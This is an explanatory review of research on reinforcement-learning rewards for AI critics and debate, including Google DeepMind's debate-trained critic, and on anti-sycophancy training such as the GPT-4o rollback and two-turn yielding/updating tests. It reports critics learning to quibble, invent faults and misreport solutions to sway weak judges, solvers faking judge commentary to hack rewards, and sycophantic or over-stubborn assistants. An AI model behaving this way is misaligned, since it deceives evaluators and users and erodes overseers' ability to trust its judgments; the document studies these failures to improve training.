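In the final version, the reward for critiques did help. The smaller of the two trained models averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, against 61.6% for a copy trained without that reward. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The model's critiques also became less formulaic. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a model rewarded only for its choices, which relied heavily on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

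### Paying for a better second attempt

Developers can train a critic without having to judge its critiques. One model answers a question, the critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. The critic earns a reward only if the revised answer is correct, so inventing faults earns nothing when the revision is wrong.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reward to code in a method called CTRL. They first trained the critic on critiques written with the help of test results, then gave it a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. On a set of hard contest problems, the programming model passed 7.9% of the time on its first attempt, 11.8% after one round of criticism and 16.2% after five.

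The trained critic's feedback led to larger changes to the programs than the programming model's criticism of its own work. Yet a single revision broke a correct program in 0.85% of all cases, down from 3.03% before reinforcement learning. The tests did not reward speed beyond meeting the time limit, and on another benchmark 16.6% of revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts.

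Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried similar rewards on school mathematics and found that they could make a critic too timid. They compared three:

- a final-answer reward, which pays 1 if the revised answer is correct;
- an improvement reward, which subtracts the score of the original answer from that of the revised one;
- a correction reward, which pays 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right and nothing if the revised answer is wrong.

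Under the final-answer and improvement rewards, the critic learned to encourage the other model to keep its answers. The other model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but the critic did little to help it fix wrong answers. Under the correction reward, the critic pushed for changes, which fixed more wrong answers but put more correct ones at risk. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either correct or incorrect answers and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues think this is because the rewards depend on the revised answer and don't account for the critic's own judgment of the original.

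A calculation shows how the odds could produce both patterns. Suppose that urging a change repairs half of all wrong answers and spoils half of all right ones, and let p be the chance that the original answer is wrong. Under the final-answer reward, urging a change gains p/2 on average and loses (1 − p)/2, so it raises the expected reward only if p is above 1/2. The improvement reward gives the same threshold, because the critic can't affect the original answer's score. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer reduces the reward by only 0.2, so urging a change raises the expected reward whenever p is above 1/6.

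The small model in these experiments got about a third of the problems wrong on its first attempt. Under the final-answer reward, a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones therefore does best by never urging a change, while under the correction reward it does best by always urging one. The same reasoning may help explain why CTRL's critic was bold. More than nine in ten first attempts at the contest problems were wrong, so urging a change put few correct programs at risk.

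### Teaching the critic to judge first

To fix this, Critique-RL rewards the critic's verdict directly. In the first stage of training, the critic says whether the original answer is correct and earns 1 if its verdict matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Correctly accepting an answer therefore earns as much as correctly objecting to one. In the second stage, the critic earns the final-answer reward plus a smaller reward for its verdict. A penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model helps it keep its ability to judge.

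With a seven-billion-parameter model, the resulting critic's feedback raised accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 75.7% to 87.7% on school problems, but only from 63.4% to 65.8% on a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The average gain over having no critic was 9.0 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for a critic trained by CTRL's method. On two kinds of problem absent from training, the average gain was 5.7 points.

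The critic's verdicts improved more than the revised answers did. On the competition problems, it judged 85% of answers correctly, compared with 71% for the CTRL critic. Tests on a smaller model suggest that rewarding both verdicts and revisions helps, though no single part of the method accounts for most of the gain. On the same problems, the full method scored 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second.

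In another test, they paired their seven-billion-parameter critics with a much larger model on theorem-based questions from subjects such as physics and finance. The larger model answered only 21.4% of the questions correctly, so a critic that approved every answer would have given the right verdict 21.4% of the time. One critic, trained by an earlier method that also rewarded later improvement, scored exactly 21.4%, and the CTRL critic scored 21.1%. These figures strongly suggest that both approved almost everything, although other patterns of error could produce the same totals.

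The Critique-RL critic gave the right verdict 46.6% of the time. That is more than twice the 21.4% it would have scored by accepting every answer, but well below the 78.6% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. It had trained on problems where the answers were right much more often, and it seems to have kept some of its tendency to accept them when most were wrong. An adviser trained on a competent ministry's drafts might similarly object too rarely to drafts from a worse ministry.

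### What each payment taught

Rewarding the critic for recall taught it to object more often, because false objections did not lower its reward. Under an F1 reward, which penalized excess objections, it learned to repeat itself instead.

None of these projects rewarded precision alone. CriticGPT came closest, since its ratings took account of nitpicks and invented bugs, and it became more careful about what it claimed. The table suggests that a reward for precision alone would teach a critic to raise only the objection it is surest of. The prime minister might then hear about a wrong total in an annex but not about the households missing from the register.

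Rewarding a critic for later improvement could teach it to give useful criticism, as CTRL shows, but it could also teach the critic to rely on how good first attempts usually are. Such an adviser can get a good deal of reward by approving every government plan when most are sound, or by demanding changes to every plan when most are poor. Also rewarding correct verdicts, as Critique-RL does, gives the adviser a reason to tell sound plans from poor ones.

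All of these rewards relied on checking the critic against a planted bug, a person's critique, a set of tests or an answer key. Most of the prime minister's plans come with none of these. Google DeepMind's debate-trained critic was rewarded for persuading a judge instead.

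## Google DeepMind's debate-trained critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to train a model to solve mathematics problems when the only available reward was a weaker model's judgment of its solutions. A model trained this way soon learns to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem, so they added a critic that argues against each solution before the judge votes. The critic was not designed as an adviser, but apart from penalties for length and format, its reward comes entirely from winning that argument. This makes the experiment a good test of what a model learns from such a reward.

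### How the debates worked

One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic, and could reason at length in private before responding in either role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training. It cast eight votes on whether to accept the solver's final answer. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's was 1 − r.

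The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The judge's prompt also included a warning that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. This was untrue of the critic's default prompt, which instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it was a fair description of how the critic behaved.

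### Why concession disappeared

Suppose the solver's answer is correct and the critic tells the judge that it found no material fault. The judge has a sound solution and no argument against it, so it accepts the answer in all eight votes. That makes r equal to 1 and the critic's reward 0.

If the critic complains instead that the problem doesn't specify whether a number must be real or complex, it may sway one vote, which would make r 7/8 and earn the critic 0.125. A quibble that sways one vote in only one debate out of ten still earns 0.0125 on average, more than conceding does, and a failed quibble carries no penalty. Conceding does no better when the answer is wrong, because it encourages the judge to accept an error that the critic could have pointed out.

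Training can turn this small difference into a habit. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several responses to the same prompt and make the ones that beat the group's average reward more likely. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of a correct solution, of which six concede and two win a vote each by quibbling. The average reward is 0.031, which only the two quibbles exceed, so training makes quibbling more likely. Google's training algorithm is proprietary and may differ in detail, but any method that increases the critic's reward should also favor quibbling.

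As this calculation predicts, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by late in training. Critics given the default prompt ended up behaving like critics told to present the strongest case against the solution. Rewards overrode the solver's instructions too. A solver told to give convincing wrong answers did so at first, but training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions.

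Developers could try to rescue concession by paying for it. Suppose that exposing a real error wins the critic six votes out of eight (0.75) and a quibble wins one (0.125). If the critic thinks an answer has probability p of being wrong, objecting earns it on average

0.75p + 0.125(1 − p) = 0.125 + 0.625p

A reward of 0.2 for conceding exceeds this when p is below 12%, and a reward of 0.4 exceeds it when p is below 44%. To set the reward, the developers would need no answer key, but they would need to know how easily quibbles sway the judge. If quibbles won three votes (0.375), the critic would never gain by conceding for 0.2. If the reward were too high, the critic would stay silent about real errors. The solver and critic would then both gain from a concession, which weakens the contest between them. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried a related idea, allowing debates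 to end in a draw. The results were similar to training without a critic, or worse.

### What the critic learned to say

The trained critic used two main strategies. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped or claims the solver had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. It also quibbled about ambiguities in the problem's wording, which occasionally won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

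In one published debate, the problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression. The solver worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that it could not, and the judge rejected the answer.

In another debate, the solver correctly found the two values of x that make three expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, and separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory and said the solver had not ruled out other values. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a manufactured objection, but one would have to ask the model a neutral question outside the debate to establish that it objected despite judging the solution correct.

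The critic was much less honest with a weaker judge. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing, routinely inventing faults and misreporting what the solution contained, and the judge was easy to sway. Almost all of the critic's valid objections were about copying mistakes. The reward formula was the same with both judges, so the critic's honesty seems to have depended largely on how well the judge could check its claims.

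Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver also became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques, and this got worse as training went on. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the easy problems led to this limit. The two experiments gave different results on whether debate keeps a judge reliable, but in both the solver improved while the critic learned to make unfounded objections.

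### The word limit

Even the better-behaved critic needed a limit on the length of its critiques. In preliminary experiments without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, whatever their merit. A solver that loses almost every debate receives nearly the same reward for right and wrong answers, so the reward does little to train it to get the mathematics right.

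The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted a penalty that grew with each extra word. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. Training was stable at all three settings, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to speaking second, because it can adapt its attack to what the solver wrote, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

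A short limit also excludes some good objections. "The tax register omits a third of poor households" fits into 50 words. Explaining how two annexes together breach a treaty may take 500, so a critic under this limit would have to leave the objection out or state it too briefly to convince anyone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but they believe that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

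### What the solver gained

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write in a very authoritative tone, rely on shortcuts and add fake commentary from the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this fake commentary. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

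The researchers measured how reliable the judge was with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which compares its verdicts with the true answers. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

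The table applies this formula to three invented judges, each of which sees 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 65 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 | 24 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Fooled by the critic | 40 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

MCC falls whether the judge accepts too much or too little, so it can be used to detect hacking by either player. In the experiment, it declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The solver trained in debates did not develop the worst behaviors of the solver trained alone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

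The solver's accuracy on problems it had not trained on peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A solver rewarded directly for matching the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training on a judge's opinion alone and training on the answer key. These figures come from four runs with a critic, three without and one with the answer key. The researchers put the probability that debate gives the higher peak at 99.87%, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

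The gain of two percentage points is modest. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, and this seems right. A developer can stop training at the peak only if somebody knows the answers, and without them, training would probably continue past the peak for the solver that trained alone. The solver that trained with the critic took longer to reach its peak, because half of each training batch went to the critic and the learning rate had to be four times lower.

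The researchers also tried asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, but this did not help. The solver learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it exploited single verdicts. Letting the solver answer the critique did help when the judge was weakened. Accuracy with that judge was then almost the same as with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

### A good opponent but a poor adviser

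A critic that quibbles about everything can still help the solver, because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge on its own gives a right answer all eight votes and a plausible wrong one seven, so the solver gains only 0.125 by being right. Now add a critic that always objects. The right answer loses one vote to a quibble, while the wrong answer loses four because the critic exposes its real error. The solver now earns 0.875 for the right answer and 0.375 for the wrong one, a difference of 0.5.

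The prime minister would not benefit in the same way, because a critic that objects to everything, like the adviser on a flat bonus, doesn't help her pick out the wrong answers. The content of the objections can help, but somebody has to check whether each one is true. In the debates, the judge did this by checking the algebra.

After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critiques. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of its merits, and they accept that it may lie. They never intended it for a use such as advising a prime minister. They were still disappointed that so many of its critiques were silly attempts to sway the judge, which they call perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work.

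A developer who wants a better adviser might therefore train it in the solver's role, so that it learns to give advice that holds up under criticism. In this experiment, however, one model played both roles, so the trained solver has also practised quibbling. Developers would need to test whether it quibbles when giving ordinary advice.

It is less clear whether the critic needs its own reward. In preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. But Kenton and colleagues also cite work by Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the best. In those experiments, adding a critic made the solver more accurate, but optimising the critic added little. If that result holds up, developers could get much of the benefit of a critic without teaching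 a model to stop conceding.

### Rewarding the critic for the true verdict

The researchers also ran two side experiments in which the critic had a reason to tell the truth. They kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic.

The first experiment removed the judge. The critic said whether the solution was right or wrong and was rewarded if its verdict was correct. It learned to do this reasonably well, which shows that the model could learn to tell many right answers from wrong ones. The debating critic's failure to concede was therefore probably due in large part to its reward.

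In the second experiment, the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the true verdict. Confirming a correct answer that the judge then accepted now earned the full reward, whereas in the debates it had earned nothing. The critic's reward rose slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its first opinion. They think it is harder to learn to persuade a judge of the truth than to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

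An adviser can therefore know that a plan is flawed and still fail to convince the person who decides. Developers who have an answer key could avoid part of this problem by rewarding the adviser for a correct verdict, as in the first experiment, and having it show that person the verdict alongside its arguments.

### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied critics that had no special training. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its answer. A critic running on the same model was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged the answer. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a program could check.

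They scored each judge by the average of its F1 scores for recognising right and wrong answers. The table gives each judge's gain, in percentage points, over its score when only the solver had argued. The other columns, calculated from their counts of the critics' verdicts, show how informative a critic's objection or agreement would have been to a listener.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Answers that were wrong | Wrong after an objection | Wrong after agreement | Judge's gain |
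|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 97% | 12% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 92% | 26% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 26% | 85% | 9% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 32% | 83% | 21% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 35% | 67% | 19% | −0.2 |

These critics conceded freely, and their objections were informative in every pairing. Their most common mistake was approving a wrong answer. They objected to right answers in 1% to 2% of the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming tasks, and some of these objections look like honest errors. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct row of a grid, misread a 6 in the solver's row as a 7, and kept objecting after the solver quoted the row again.

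Good objections did not always help the judge. The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. The gains in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero. Elasky and colleagues find that the critic helped when two conditions held: the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. The gpt-oss critic failed the first condition because it was no better at this than the smaller model it was supposed to help.

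The second condition is more worrying for a busy government. The researchers had another language model review transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. The three judges that gained from a critic had checked the matter for themselves in at least 91% of these debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases when only the solver argued, but in only 31% when there was also a critic. It apparently tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking.

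In one successful debate, a program had to build a tree whose branches met a numerical target, and the critic argued that the program accepted impossibly low targets. The judge checked this by inventing a three-node test that neither side had tried, and the program failed it. In another debate, with gpt-oss as the judge, the critic correctly named an input for which a program would fail, but the judge dismissed the criticism by describing a special rule that the program did not contain.

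The study has only five pairings, and both conditions fail together in the last two, so it can't establish how much each condition matters. It does suggest that the prime minister should test a critic before installing it. She could take old plans whose results are known, compare the critic's verdicts with her officials', and see whether the officials still look things up after reading its critique. A single critique may be enough, since further rounds of argument made almost no difference to the verdicts in the study.

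### Advice without an answer key

The judges in these experiments could, in principle, work out the answer themselves. Officials can't check most government advice this way. They can count the households missing from the tax register, but they won't know until next year whether the payments arrived on time, and counting can't settle whether lower public debt is worth a colder winter for some families. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when a question has no objective answer.

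A reward for persuading the judge would then favour the objections that are hardest to refute. Suppose the judge looks up any claim about the register, so a false one sways no votes, but a warning that the plan could damage public trust sways two of the eight votes whatever the plan is. A critic that has found no real flaw gets a reward of 0 for the false claim and 0.25 for the warning. It would learn to give this warning every time, as a ritual objection. The quibbles over ambiguous wording in the mathematics debates look like a milder form of the same problem.

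Other work also raises concerns about judges that have no answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that developers who train a model on such judges' verdicts wrongly assume that the verdicts track correctness. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* argues that persuasiveness tracks quality less closely as a task gets bigger and a non-expert runs short of time and attention. A prime minister reading a 400-page plan is in much the same position.

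When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, what the solver learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If they are right, an adviser trained on a few hundred policy drafts might learn what sways its judge long before it learns much about policy.

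Developers would also struggle to notice, because they can't calculate accuracy or MCC without the true answers. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues propose using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives some support for this. When a small model served as the judge, its scores for the model in training rose quickly, but a stronger judge's scores showed only limited improvement. However, a second judge may share the weaknesses of the first. In the same paper, another model learned to write answers designed to sway its judge, and these also scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers.

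The strongest argument for a critic here is that it can break a large judgement into smaller ones. A judge who could never have found a hidden confounding factor in an experiment, or the one bad assumption a plan rests on, may be able to check it once the critic points it out. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will work this way in open-ended fields but have not tested it. Developers could encourage this by rewarding only objections that name something officials can look up, such as the coverage of the register. The adviser would then have no incentive to raise questions of value, and the prime minister would have to rely on people to raise them.

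In each of Google DeepMind's debates, the critic spoke only once, so it never had to respond to an answer. An adviser in conversation has to judge the replies to its objections. If the prime minister says that her officials have repaired the register, the adviser must decide whether she has given it a good reason to withdraw its objection or is only pressuring it.

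## Training assistants to resist pressure, and the loss of justified changes of mind

Developers of chat assistants usually want an assistant that keeps a correct answer even when the user dislikes it, which is a narrower goal than building a critic. The prime minister might answer a warning about the tax register with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", or with an audit showing that officials added the missing households last month. Only the audit is a reason to withdraw the warning. If training against sycophancy rewards only holding firm, it risks over-correction, in which the model starts to reject correct claims or valid evidence.

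### How the GPT-4o update got through

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

When a reward adds up several signals, a small change in their weights can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a candid answer to the prime minister scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 1.0 lower on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.12. If the split changes to 70% and 30%, the candid answer trails by 0.02, and training begins to favour flattery.

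The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. It had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the few users who tried it before release liked it, as people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead, finishing the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

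OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. Its published list of improvements does not mention a test for needless disagreement. Without one, a developer can't detect over-correction, because a model that rejected everything its users said would score perfectly on sycophancy tests.

### Penalties for flattery

Once developers have a sycophancy score, they can also train on it by subtracting it from each answer's reward. Unlike a reward for objections, this penalty leaves the adviser free to concede. If the adviser says that the register now covers everyone and the plan is ready, it has flattered nobody and loses no reward. But the penalty depends on the score's accuracy, and some common scores count courtesy as flattery.

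In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested four indicators that researchers use to measure "social" sycophancy: validating the user, being indirect, accepting the user's framing and being positive. From a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, they chose posts whose top-ranked comment said the poster had. A language model then rewrote these comments to engage more with the poster's point of view without changing the verdict. The rewritten comments kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but scored as substantially more sycophantic.

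People preferred the courteous versions. In an experiment with 200 participants, the rewrites of human comments scored 1.5 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale, and participants thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. The rewrites of comments by language models scored only 0.13 points higher, perhaps because the originals were already polite.

Isley and colleagues studied evaluations and did not train a model on these scores. If developers did, an adviser that told the prime minister "I can see why you want to move quickly, but a third of poor households would get nothing" would probably score lower than one that gave the same warning curtly. The prime minister might be less inclined to listen to the curt adviser. The researchers also found that asking a model to be more receptive could make it more deferential, but that anchoring it first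 to its own independent judgment largely avoided this. Developers who want to penalise flattery would do well to score the verdict and the tone separately.

### A test that separates pressure from evidence

To find out whether training against sycophancy also makes a model stubborn, researchers have to measure both kinds of changed answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a study led from the University of Illinois Chicago, did this with a test of two turns. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" If the answer is wrong, the model receives a note containing evidence for the right one. The test gives two rates:

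yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure / all right first answers

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all wrong first answers

A good assistant has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Ma and colleagues measured updating twice, presenting the same evidence once as a reference note and once as the user's own opinion ("I think ...").

They tested four open-weight models, with three to eight billion parameters, on four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers obscure people and things, EX-FEVER contains claims to be judged true or false, and AQuA contains algebra problems with five possible answers. The table gives each model's average rates before any training.

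| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Three of the models gave up about half or more of their correct answers when a user only expressed doubt. All four were also less willing to accept evidence when the user presented it as an opinion. This is partly reasonable, since anyone can assert something, but the content was identical. An AI adviser may give less weight to an audit's findings when a prime minister describes them than when she pastes them in.

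### What the training did

The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. One set of pairs taught the model to keep a right answer under pressure, and another taught it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. They trained each model on each set alone and on both together.

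The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B changed, in percentage points. The two updating figures are for the reference note and the user's opinion.

| Dataset | Pressure pairs only: yielding | Pressure pairs only: updating | Both sets: yielding | Both sets: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
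| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training on the pressure pairs alone reduced yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. At its rate before training, the model would first judge 626 of 1,000 claims correctly. If users challenge every right answer without evidence, the training saves 206 of them (32.9% of 626). If users supply a reference note for each of the 374 wrong answers, the training prevents 201 corrections (53.7% of 374). The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, even before counting a 7.1-point fall in the accuracy of first answers. Such training is worthwhile only if users exert pressure more often than they bring evidence.

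Some of the updating lost on EX-FEVER may have been indiscriminate flipping rather than real updating. The only possible answers are true and false, so a model that flips its answer after any second message will abandon every right answer and correct every wrong one. Before training, Llama-3.1 came fairly close to this, with a yielding rate of 91% and an updating rate of 80%. But flipping can't explain the whole loss, because updating also fell sharply on AQuA, which has five options.

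On PopQA, the same training made the model yield less to pressure and correct more of its mistakes. Training a model to resist pressure therefore does not have to make it less open-minded.

Training on the pressure pairs reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 at least one updating rate also fell. Some of these declines were very small, such as the 3.0-point fall for Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA, which amounts to about two questions.

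The training failed to reduce yielding in the other four combinations, all of which involved Qwen3-8B, the model that yielded least to begin with. After training, it yielded more on every dataset, by between 4.5 and 17.4 points. A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, because Qwen3 had 1,006 pressure pairs and Llama-3.1 had only 336. Ma and colleagues count these cases as failures rather than trade-offs. For developers, they show that such training can backfire on a model that already resists pressure fairly well.

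Training only on the evidence pairs often caused the opposite problem. On AQuA, it increased Llama-3.1's updating after a reference note by 15.0 points, but also its yielding by 11.7 points. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the preferred replies, produced trade-offs similar to those of DPO.

### Why training on both helped only partly

Joint training largely undid the damage on EX-FEVER. Llama-3.1 kept most of its new resistance to pressure, and its updating rates rose slightly instead of falling sharply. Joint training improved some measures without worsening any in nine of the 16 combinations, but it worsened at least one measure in the other seven, three of which again involved Qwen3.

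To find out why, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and each attention head (a component that moves information between words) contributed to the model's shift between the right and wrong answers after a user's message. They did this separately for messages that applied pressure and messages that gave evidence, then compared the components that contributed most. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both, depending on the model. Across all four datasets, the overlap ranged from 38% to 90%, whereas two random selections would share less than 0.03%.

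They also measured the average direction in which each kind of message moved the model's internal activations. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between the pressure and evidence directions, averaged over each model's layers, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models.

If the directions associated with yielding and updating have a cosine of 0.6, pushing the model one unit away from yielding also pushes it 0.6 units away from updating. Developers can avoid this by first removing the part of the yielding direction that it shares with updating, which leaves a direction of length 0.8 at right angles to the updating direction. The researchers tried this on TruthfulQA by adjusting activations while the models answered. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from five to ten out of 36, though the gains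 were small.

The shared components could hinder joint training, because the two sets of examples may pull the same neurons in different directions, but they don't prove that this happened. Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of message with a conversation that had no second message, so part of the overlap may reflect components that respond to any further message from the user. They confirmed that the components affect each behaviour, but did not test whether the two behaviours share a mechanism.

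Another limit is that the study used only correct evidence. An adviser that believed any official-looking note would get a perfect updating score, but in government someone may well paste in a misleading briefing.

### Rejecting users who are right

Users often have the right answer but no evidence to hand. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using 1,000 questions that a model had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer and added "I am not sure", and the researchers measured how often the model accepted the correction.

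Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models without such training, prompted to reason step by step, accepted 61% to 75%. The size of the loss is uncertain because there is no figure for models with neither the training nor the prompt. Still, the gap suggests that the fine-tuning made models more likely to reject what users say, whether or not the users are right.

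The step-by-step models readily accepted good suggestions but did badly when the user was wrong, so accepting suggestions is not good in itself. The message in this test closely resembles the one that Ma and colleagues used as pressure, in which the user proposes a wrong answer. Because the model can't tell from the wording whether the user is right, it has to go back to the question and check in order to do well in both cases.

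The researchers' own method, SMART, trains the model to do that checking. It first searches through many lines of reasoning for each question, trying more alternatives where the model is uncertain. Each step gets a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer, and the finished line of reasoning gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct. SMART then uses reinforcement learning to train the model on these lines of reasoning and their rewards.

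Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one of them has a 90% chance. A step that moves the model from the first state to the second therefore earns about 0.53, before the researchers rescale the rewards. Taken literally, the formula would give the same reward for becoming just as confident in a wrong answer, so the reward for a correct final answer has to discourage reasoning that leads to wrong ones.

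SMART helped models keep right answers under pressure and still accept valid corrections. When a user challenged right answers, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 57.8% to 13.2%, and SMART brought it back to 59.6%. The trained models also accepted 65% to 80% of valid corrections, while models trained with a standard reinforcement learning method that relied on the final answer alone accepted 36% to 50%.

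The skill carried over only partly to new situations. A Llama 2 model trained to resist one form of sycophancy, either backing down when challenged or adopting a mistake in the user's question, got 32% to 35% of answers right when it faced the other form. Models trained to resist both got around 50% right. The method also needs questions with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on small models that are now old.

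### Retreating into uncertainty

An adviser can also avoid both agreeing and disagreeing by saying that it does not know. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They gave 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches to versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, each tested with and without reasoning before the answer. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

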